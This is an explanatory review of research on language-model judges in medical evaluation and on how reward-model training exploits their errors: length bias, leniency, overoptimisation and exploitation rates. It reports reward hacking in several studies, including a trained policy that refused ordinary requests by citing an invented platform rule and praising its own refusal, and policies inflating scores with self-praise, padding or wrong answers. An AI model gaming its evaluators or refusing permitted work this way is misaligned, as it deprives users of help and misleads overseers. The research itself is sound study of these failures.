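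An odds ratio of 83 doesn't mean that Gemini's marks, which only go up to 5, were 83 times as high. The largest ratios may also be inflated and very imprecise, because in several comparisons the raters used some marks rarely or never. For Gemini on persuasiveness, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20 to 224. Di Pumpo and colleagues therefore give more weight to the direction and consistency of the differences than to their size. A simpler analysis that divided the marks into two groups found differences in the same direction.

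When Di Pumpo and colleagues repeated the same prompt ten times, the judges' scores were fairly stable. Each judge's agreement with itself was between 0.68 and 0.84 on Gwet's AC2, a measure similar to kappa. The leniency was therefore mostly systematic, and averaging repeated scores from the same judge would not remove it. The experts' own median agreement was 0.62 on the same measure, and the researchers treat the experts' ratings as a benchmark and not as the truth. They conclude only that judges and experts use the rating scale differently, not that the judges are wrong.

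It is less clear why the judges were lenient. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes language models agreeable, even when they rate a text. Their study didn't test this idea, and the Rwandan results don't fit it well. In Rwanda, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians but GPT-5 was much harsher, although developers train both kinds of model on preferences. Di Pumpo and colleagues hypothesise that Claude and Gemini gave low marks for information quality because the texts lacked citations or didn't discuss uncertainty. They also used the judges through ordinary chat websites. Developers training a model would normally connect to the judge by software with fixed settings, which could change how lenient it is.

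### Which kinds of leniency affect training

A judge that scores every reply two points too high is a serious problem for deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to release, but much less of a problem for GRPO, where an equal shift cancels out. An extra point for persuasiveness also cancels out if every reply gets it. The differences between qualities in Di Pumpo and colleagues' results therefore don't show by themselves that training on these judges would go wrong.

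Extra marks for length don't cancel out, and they can reverse the training update. Suppose a clinician would give 8 out of 10 to a short reply that sends the parent of the feverish baby to 111, and 7 to a longer one that gives the same advice after several paragraphs of background. If an AI judge gave the same marks but added more than one for the extra length, it would score the longer reply higher, and training would favour it.

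| Reply | Clinician's score | Judge adds 2 to long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 (advantage +1) | 8 (advantage −1) |
| Long | 7 (advantage −1) | 9 (advantage +1) |

With the bonus for length, the update is exactly the opposite of what the clinician's scores would have produced.

Williams and colleagues found that some AI judges were lenient towards longer responses. They estimated that each standard step in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5. The clinicians' figure may simply mean that longer responses were slightly better. The odds were multiplied by 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini, even though the prompt told the judges not to let length affect their ratings.

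The best judge for evaluation may therefore not be the best one for training. Claude's average ratings were closest to the clinicians', while GPT-5's were far lower. But GRPO would cancel out uniformly low ratings like GPT-5's and not a preference for length like Claude's, so on this point alone GPT-5 would be the safer source of rewards.

Developers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount either. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, compared its own judge's HealthBench scores for one model with those OpenAI had published. Its judge gave the model higher scores on the full benchmark and on the hard questions, but a score 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on.

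Leniency can also make a criterion useless for training. In Rwanda, the judges gave almost every response full marks for avoiding demographic bias, although local clinicians saw problems in some of them. If a developer used those scores as a reward, the criterion would add the same amount to almost every reply, and the policy would learn almost nothing from it. The developer would still see consistently high scores on a safety criterion.

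### Strong and weak results

The most impressive agreement comes from a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians independently reviewed 1,285 exchanges with 112 real patients, deciding whether each question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had responded properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help where necessary. An LLM judge assessed the same two points, following the physicians' rules step by step with access to approved clinical guidance. It agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

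The researchers had refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions and left them unchanged for the real ones, so this was a fair test. The physicians found 357 inappropriate responses, and the judge approved 35 of them, about one in ten. It also rejected 50 responses that the physicians had accepted, half of them for being incomplete or too general. The main reservation is that the assistant and the judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Collaco and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results. The judge's high agreement with physicians limits how many errors the shared model could have caused on these questions, but it doesn't show how the judge would perform on another company's assistant.

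Croxford and colleagues reported similar success with summaries of patients' records. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, an early version of their work, explains that they used an existing instrument for rating summaries and chose the ICC as their main measure. Genovese and colleagues report that the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians, and that the median difference between their scores was zero.

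*RECAP* (Srinivasan, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), which developed a way of prompting chatbots to respond to patients' emotions, found much weaker agreement. Two oncology fellows and five AI judges rated the same 100 responses to fictional cancer patients. The judges' ratings had correlations of 0.09 to 0.26 with the fellows' average ratings. All five judges scored the responses too high, GPT-4o-mini by 1.3 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them only moderately too high but had the lowest correlation, so correcting its leniency would not have made it a good judge.

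These figures cover all five qualities that the fellows rated. The judges agreed with the fellows most on whether a response recognised the patient's emotions, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. For completeness and trustworthiness, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.05.

The fellows hardly agreed with each other either. Their ratings were within one point of each other 78.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to one fellow being stricter, with an average rating of 2.61 against 3.50, and say that the two agreed about which responses were better. However, the correlation between their rankings, which strictness doesn't affect, was only 0.20. No judge could have agreed closely with both fellows, so the judges' low correlations with them are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem.

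Diekmann and colleagues, whose work Genovese and colleagues review, give a clearer picture of what judges find difficult. They had three experts label each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and tested five judges against the middle label. The judges' average accuracy varied greatly with the quality they were assessing:

| Quality | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.990 |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 0.976 |
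| Likelihood of harm | 0.786 |
| Extent of possible harm | 0.700 |
| Missing content | 0.682 |
| Empathy | 0.486 |

Since nearly all the answers agreed with scientific consensus, a judge could score well on that measure by approving every answer. Diekmann and colleagues checked for this with 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them. The low figures for missing content and harm are more troubling for health communication. The reply advising a parent to watch her baby overnight is dangerous because of what it leaves out, even though its statements are mostly true.

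### Why the task matters

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix different measures, so they show a trend rather than exact differences. Genovese and colleagues likewise conclude that judges agree with clinicians more on observable qualities, such as factual support and contradictions, than on empathy or the severity of harm.

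A likely reason is that some tasks give the judge something to check the answer against. Collaco and colleagues' judge had clinical guidance and a set of decision rules, and Croxford and colleagues' judge had the patient's records. Without such reference material or a rubric, a judge has to infer what a complete answer would contain in order to detect missing content.

The best judge in Williams and colleagues' study matched the clinicians on only 4 of 11 qualities, and the best weighted combination of judges matched them on 5. Williams and colleagues suspect these results were so much worse than HealthBench's because their judges had to rate broad qualities from 1 to 5, whereas HealthBench's judges check whether a response meets a specific criterion. Their judges also penalised missing information more than irrelevant material, which doesn't quite fit with Diekmann and colleagues' low figure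 for missing content. The two projects used different models and scales, and newer judges may be better at spotting omissions.

Detailed instructions can bring AI judges closer to human ratings of subjective qualities, but not reliably. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which AI judges rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online therapy sessions. Detailed guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by nearly a quarter, and the best judge reached about 0.50. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) added detailed rules to the prompts of six open models scoring German clinical texts. The rules moved the models' scores further from the experts', while adding examples of experts' ratings brought most of them closer.

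Pakull and colleagues also found that AI judges can make large errors despite good overall agreement with experts. Across all criteria, the judges often agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other. Yet when the researchers replaced the experts with one of the best-performing judges, 57.2% of the ratings changed. On summaries of medical reports, that judge scored brevity 1.31 points too high on average and thoroughness about half a point too low. It overrated the usefulness of these summaries and underrated that of nursing summaries, so a correction based on one kind of document would have made its scores for the other less accurate.

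In one test, AI judges had to find errors that could cause harm in letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and the prompt, they found between 13% and 90% of the serious errors. The judge that found 90% also raised many false alarms. In training, a false alarm lowers the reward for a good letter, so a developer can't solve the problem simply by choosing the judge that flags the most errors.

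### The ceiling set by experts' disagreement

Clinicians often disagree about the same answer, so an AI judge can't agree with all of them. HealthBench has the most evidence on this because at least two physicians assessed each response against each criterion in its validation data. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was higher for emergency referrals (25.8%) and highest for whether a response should ask for more context (30%).

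Li and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians and 0.572 to 0.706 between HealthBench's judge and physicians. By this measure, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* tested Google's Gemma-4-31B as a judge on the same data and obtained 0.698, higher than the 0.672 for the physicians.

An AI judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most common opinion, so a higher agreement figure doesn't mean that it has better clinical judgement. Suppose two of three physicians say that a reply meets a criterion. A judge that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three physicians, but only one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees.

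How closely a judge can be expected to agree with physicians also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with a consensus. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians' verdicts matched each other with an F1 of 0.756, but matched the final agreed verdicts at 0.858 and 0.898. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the agreed verdicts came partly from the physicians' own. The difference still helps explain Collaco and colleagues' high kappa, since they compared their judge with a consensus rather than individual physicians.

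Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement and found little that would predict it. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises because the analysis used the same verdicts to measure quality and disagreement, but a smaller effect remained after the researchers allowed for that. This matters for GRPO because the policy's replies to one question are often similar in quality, so training may depend on the distinctions experts agree on least.

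Some disagreement is avoidable. When a question was ambiguous or lacked important information, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. If the parent's message didn't mention the baby's age, for example, physicians could reasonably differ over whether the reply should send her to 111. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Clearer test questions would help only a little, because ambiguity and missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

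The low figure for individual strictness suggests that physicians mostly disagree case by case. A judge that prefers long replies, however, applies that preference to every question. Agreement rates don't capture this difference, so a judge could have the same macro F1 as a physician and still be the riskier source of rewards.

In the study by Pakull and colleagues, the judges' errors were slightly smaller on average where the experts agreed more. The paper reports that the judges' ratings differed most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous, which would mean that disagreement among the experts could not explain the difference. But its measure compares the whole spread of ratings, and it penalises any departure more heavily when all the experts chose the same mark.

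### How often researchers check their judges

Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human experts to validate the judge. The other 36 used a median of three. Bias testing was rarer, and 36 of the 49 studies reported none. Only one tested whether the judge favoured longer answers, only one looked at demographic bias, and none examined whether the judge's verdicts stayed the same over time. Three studies used the judge's scores for training, where an undetected preference for length would do the most damage.

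A larger review by a different team, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It covered 134 studies and found that judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, although agreement varied substantially between tasks. The two reviews are compatible, because the good results come from studies that compared the judge with people and don't show how well unchecked judges perform. Unchecked judges could well be worse, since researchers who validate a judge may also choose more suitable tasks and write better instructions.

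### Whose judgement counts

None of the comparisons described here used patients' ratings as the reference. Human evaluation of medical chatbots has the same gap. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that the most common evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty, usually in panels of five or fewer, even in studies about health information for the public.

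Clinicians are the right people to ask about the dose of a drug, but patients and physicians may rate the empathy of the same reply differently and each have good reasons. The parent of the feverish baby might feel most understood by a reply that says she is doing everything right and can wait until morning, but a physician would see that as false reassurance. A judge that matched the parent's rating would reward it, while one that matched the physician's might reward replies that physicians consider kind and parents find cold. Developers therefore need to decide whose opinion each part of the reward should represent. For instance, physicians could assess whether the advice is safe, and parents whether it is clear and considerate.

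AI judges may agree more closely with laypeople than with experts. Pakull and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, and they used only expert ratings for that reason. Agreement with laypeople doesn't make the judges good substitutes for patients, because a layperson who reads a reply for a study has no sick child to worry about and doesn't have to act on the advice.

Agreement with clinicians also changed with language. Williams and colleagues repeated their comparison with responses in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Scores from MedGemma, Google's medical model, were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' on the five-point scale than in English, and more lenient. GPT-5's scores were 0.12 points further away and harsher, while those from GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, were 0.13 points closer. A developer who had validated any of these judges in English could not have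 predicted which way its scores would shift in Kinyarwanda.

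## How training exploits the judge's mistakes

Agreement studies test a judge on existing replies, but in training the replies change in response to the judge's scores. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the algorithm reinforces it either way.

Suppose a judge gives full marks for urgent referral to any reply that mentions a doctor. Of the replies to the parent of the feverish baby, one in a hundred is very warm and suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts all week. The judge's mistake would hardly change the average score in an evaluation, but in training this reply can outscore replies that send the parent to 111, because it gets the referral marks as well as the marks for warmth. The policy then writes more replies like it, so an error that affected 1% of replies can end up affecting most of them, even though the judge hasn't changed.

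Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it was meant to represent doesn't improve or gets worse. Repeatedly selecting high-scoring outputs is enough to cause this, without any intention to deceive on the policy's part.

### How much of a higher score is real

A simple calculation shows what selection does. Suppose the policy writes 16 replies to one question, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The judge's scores and the replies' true quality both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of ρ between them. On average, the top-scored of 16 replies scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The improvement in its true quality, also in standard deviations, is smaller:

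gain in quality = ρ × gain in score

| Correlation between score and quality | Best of 16: gain in score | Gain in quality | Best of 32: gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 0.7 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 2.07 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 2.07 | 0.41 |

The score rises by the same amount whether the judge is perfect or nearly useless, so the developer cannot tell from the rise alone how good the judge is. The bottom row is realistic. In *RECAP*, the judges' correlations with the oncology fellows were between 0.09 and 0.26.

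*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same relationship in points instead of standard deviations. If a score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, the share of any rise in score that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores, which equals ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, a reply that scores two points above average is about one point above average in true quality. With a correlation of 0.2, only 4% of the difference in score reflects quality.

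The calculation assumes that the 16 replies are independent, that the correlation holds among replies to the same question, and that it is as strong among the top-scored replies as among the rest. A judge may separate good replies from bad ones across a varied test set but do much worse on 16 similar replies from one policy. Keeping the best reply is also a single round of selection, whereas GRPO reinforces every above-average reply and repeats this for thousands of questions.

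Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that real reward models behave much like this simple picture. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. Each small model then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192. The greatest improvement in quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preferences, the pattern they had derived for choosing among normal random variables with noisy feedback. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, and it implies that each tenfold increase in preference data brings less improvement than the one before. However, they only tested selection among existing answers and didn't train a policy.

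### When more training makes answers worse

Under these assumptions, harder selection never lowers quality if the correlation is positive. In practice, quality often falls, possibly because very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, or because the judge becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed how very large judging errors affect selection. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much less rare than in a normal one. A judge with heavy-tailed errors might usually score within half a point of the truth but give one reply in ten thousand a score that is far too high. As selection becomes stricter, the top-scored reply is increasingly likely to have been chosen because of such an error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of quality, and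 quality has a lighter tail, the selected replies eventually become no better than the average reply before selection. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, quality can keep rising.

Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard, the penalty for drifting from the original model. Developers measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same answers. If a few answers have enormous undeserved scores, a policy can get a high average reward by producing them very occasionally, which barely increases the penalty. Such policies provably exist, but the proof doesn't show that training would find them.

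The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed scores. A judge that marks out of ten also can't make errors of unlimited size, which rules out the most extreme form of reward hacking. However, the policy can still learn to produce only replies that score ten but deserve four. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, so their reassuring theoretical result, which assumes independence, may not apply.

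Gao and colleagues had already measured the decline in 2022. Because human ratings were too expensive for a large experiment, they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. When the developer simply picks the best of many answers, the gold-standard score followed a simple curve:

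gold-standard score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors erode that improvement. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve that includes a logarithm. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier.

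Gao and colleagues think most of the decline happened because the policy's answers became unlike any the reward model had learned from. In their example, if longer answers were usually better in the preference data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text that no longer helps. In the fever case, replies that list some warning signs may be better than replies that list none, but a policy that has learned to list thirty will make the instruction to call 111 hard to find.

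### What a weak judge does to medical training

Gao and colleagues used general instructions and small reward models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with medical questions, rubrics and language models as judges. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge checked them against a rubric, and the researchers updated the policy with GRPO.

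The runs in each subject differed only in the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also gave the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which is much more expensive to run. A reference panel of three more advanced models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, assessed the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. Any difference between the training judge's reward and the panel's therefore comes from the judges.

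To find out how much of the policy's apparent progress was real, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the exploitation rate is 40%.

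| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
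| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the policy's new gains. An agreement rate of 83% might have looked good enough to a developer choosing a cheap judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers overall, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

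The rise in the exploitation rate is stronger evidence of exploitation than the level of the rate. The training judge's verdicts vary a little from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria will count as newly credited by chance, and some of those credits will be wrong even if the policy has learned nothing. These chance credits also make up a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows. This could explain part of the rise with the weak judge, but progress also slowed with the strong judge, and the exploitation rate stayed flat there.

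Training with the weak judge did make the answers better at first. The panel's own reward for the medical policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. HealthBench, which was not part of the training, followed the same pattern on 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
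| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

At step 50 the choice of judge made no difference. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell, while the strong judge's policy kept improving until about step 350 and stayed near its best. After its peak, the weak judge's policy lost about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their published scores give 19%). It still finished well above the original model, so in this experiment training with a weak judge was better than no training, though stopping at step 200 would have been better still. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run for each combination of judge and subject, so how much these curves would vary between runs is unknown.

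### Three ways in which judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case without mentioning the medical or scientific content, then sorted the descriptions into three types. The table illustrates each type with the example of the feverish baby.

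| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Example of a criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Tells the parent to call 111 and not to give paracetamol | Tells her to call 111 but doesn't mention paracetamol |
| Treating something implied as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | Explains that a fever at this age can mean a serious illness | Tells her to call 111 without giving a reason |
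| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Tells the parent to seek urgent advice today | Suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts all week |

The first type occurred even though the judge's instructions were to count a criterion with several parts as met only if the reply met all of them. A developer can't rely on such an instruction to fix the problem, but could split the criterion into separate criteria, one for each part.

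The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from rubric checking in general, not from one model's particular weaknesses. Their method may explain part of the similarity, since the same two models described and sorted every case.

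These shares don't measure how harmful the mistakes are. The parent who calls 111 without knowing why is much safer than the one who waits a week, but if the two criteria have equal weight, the exploitation rate counts both mistakes equally. The strong judge's rate of 15–21% could therefore include very few harmful mistakes or a worrying number of them.

### A signal for when to stop

If quality rises and then falls, a developer needs to know when to stop training. The training judge's score doesn't show this, because it peaked at or near the final checkpoint in all four main runs. The exploitation rate would help, but calculating it requires three advanced models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a less demanding signal, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions.

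At each checkpoint, they give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy makes those same answers when its instructions include the rubric, and again when it has only the question:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The averages are per token (a word or part of a word) so that long answers don't count for more. The gap is normally negative, because answers written from a rubric are more probable when the rubric is provided. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to give that kind of answer without the rubric. If training starts to teach the policy something else, such as wording that the judge wrongly credits, the gap stops closing or widens again.

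The comparison works because the policy answers much better when it can see the rubric. With the rubric in its instructions, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, while the policy trained against the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it. Answers written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, which gave the researchers a stable target.

In every main run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The two coincided at step 250 in the medical run with the weak judge and at step 200 in the one with the 14-billion-parameter policy. With the largest policy, the gap came closest to zero 75 steps before panel reward peaked. Stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have had a modest benefit in these three medical runs. It would have lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing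 the checkpoint with the highest training score.

Computing the signal requires the policy's probabilities, which a developer training an open model has. The signal also relies on the rubric to define a good answer, so it can't detect when answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers can get worse overall even when a strong judge applies the rubric well, because rubrics leave out important faults.

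### Judges with a known bias

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built judges with a known bias by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a reply had one chosen feature. The features were particular words, good wishes, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on the combined score and tracked the original score separately. They did separate runs on HealthBench and on a general test of instruction following.

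In six of the eight combinations of bias and task, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its combined score rose while the original score stalled or fell. Downstream tests showed how much this cost on HealthBench:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge without an added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for good wishes | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

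Training with the ordinary judge improved the model. The first two biases removed much of that improvement, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training.

The policy began to exploit the biases anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training on good answers then also made the feature more common, and the bonus increased it further. In a health chatbot, a bias towards a kind closing sentence could be easy to exploit because many good replies already have one. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two combinations without reward hacking, the policy hardly ever produced the feature, so there was little for training to reinforce.

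The bonus was large, since Wang and colleagues counted any original score above 0.5 as a success. A real judge's biases are usually weaker and may take longer to do damage. The original score came from an AI judge, so the experiment isolates the effect of the added bias but can't show what clinicians would have thought of the replies.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A more capable judge should be harder to exploit, and one way to make a judge more capable is to have it reason in writing before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that do this with judges that score immediately. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on general requests. They then used the smaller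 judges' scores to train policies.

When the judges scored without reasoning first, the policies reached almost the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B solved the problem. When the judges had learned to reason from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose too, which looked like a success.

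The researchers read the answers of the most successful policy and found that it had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it cited an invented platform rule against writing essays and added a note that the refusal was correct. All of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick. GPT-4.1, the judge that HealthBench uses, chose the policy's creative writing over a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

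A person would easily spot a refusal like this, which in a health chatbot would leave the parent without advice. The more general problem is that a policy trained on a small judge learned a trick that also worked on two much larger judges. The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B did not predict this problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that scored immediately using a rubric reached 89.7 and one that reasoned first reached 89.3, yet training on them had very different results.

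### How far to trust a reference panel made of models

Clinicians did not rate the trained policy's replies in any of these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' results depend on a panel of three models being right when it unanimously rejects a criterion. The researchers treat the panel as a better judge, not as the truth, and they compared it with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' with a macro F1 of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for the strong training judge and 76.3 for the weak one.

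This supports the ranking of the judges, but the panel was only about four points better than the weak judge, so an expert might have agreed with the weak judge on some of the criteria counted as exploited. The experts also assessed answers that older GPT-4 models had written for other questions and rubrics. Nobody checked the panel on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a judge, and Liu and colleagues' results show that such answers can mislead judges that perform well on ordinary answers.

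The panel's mistakes could distort the exploitation rate in either direction. The rate is too high if the panel wrongly rejects good answers, and too low if it shares a mistake with the training judge, because the undeserved credit then counts as real progress. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes the first problem less likely and the second more likely. The rise from 39% to 65% is harder to attribute to the panel's mistakes. The strong judge's policy also wrote answers almost three times as long by the end, and its rate didn't rise, which suggests that the panel didn't just become stricter as answers got longer. The HealthBench scores also support the panel, although they came from another model, GPT-4.1, and not from a person.

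In school mathematics the correct answers are known, so a judge can be checked without relying on another model's opinion. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on a judge's opinion of whether a solution was correct, without showing the judge the right answer. In one of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the share of new solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In another, the judge ended up accepting almost every solution, though only 2% were correct. One accepted solution was right at every step until the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

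When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve with either reward. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less badly, which agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong judges. Even the best judge in the experiment accepted around half of the wrong solutions late in training, and a wrong sum is much easier to recognise than a missing warning about a seven-week-old's fever.

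## When the scoring checklist rewards worse answers

Even a judge that made no mistakes would reward only what its rubric lists. To test how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models on the reference panel compare answers to 500 questions from the medical policy trained against their strong judge and from the untrained model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

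The same models judged both times, so the reversal comes from the rubrics and not from a difference in the judges' ability. The exploitation rate can't detect this problem, because it compares two sets of verdicts on the same rubric. When the panel worked without rubrics, it also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
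| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. But higher rubric scores were barely associated with a higher proportion of false claims, so the policy seems to have added errors mainly by making more claims. The extra errors still matter, for example if one gives a parent false information about paracetamol.

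The panel's instructions may have widened the gap, because under them a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. This is a sensible rule for medical advice, but a judge without it might have scored the trained policy higher. A better training judge did help, as the loss of overall quality in medicine was more than twice as large when the weak judge gave the rewards.

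On HealthBench questions, the pattern was the same but much weaker. Overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and safety barely changed. This policy's HealthBench score had risen by almost half during training, but HealthBench is itself a rubric, so that rise may have overstated the improvement.

### What rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for making a specific statement, and most of the rest was for listing items, writing in a certain style or adding a safety disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and unwanted content.

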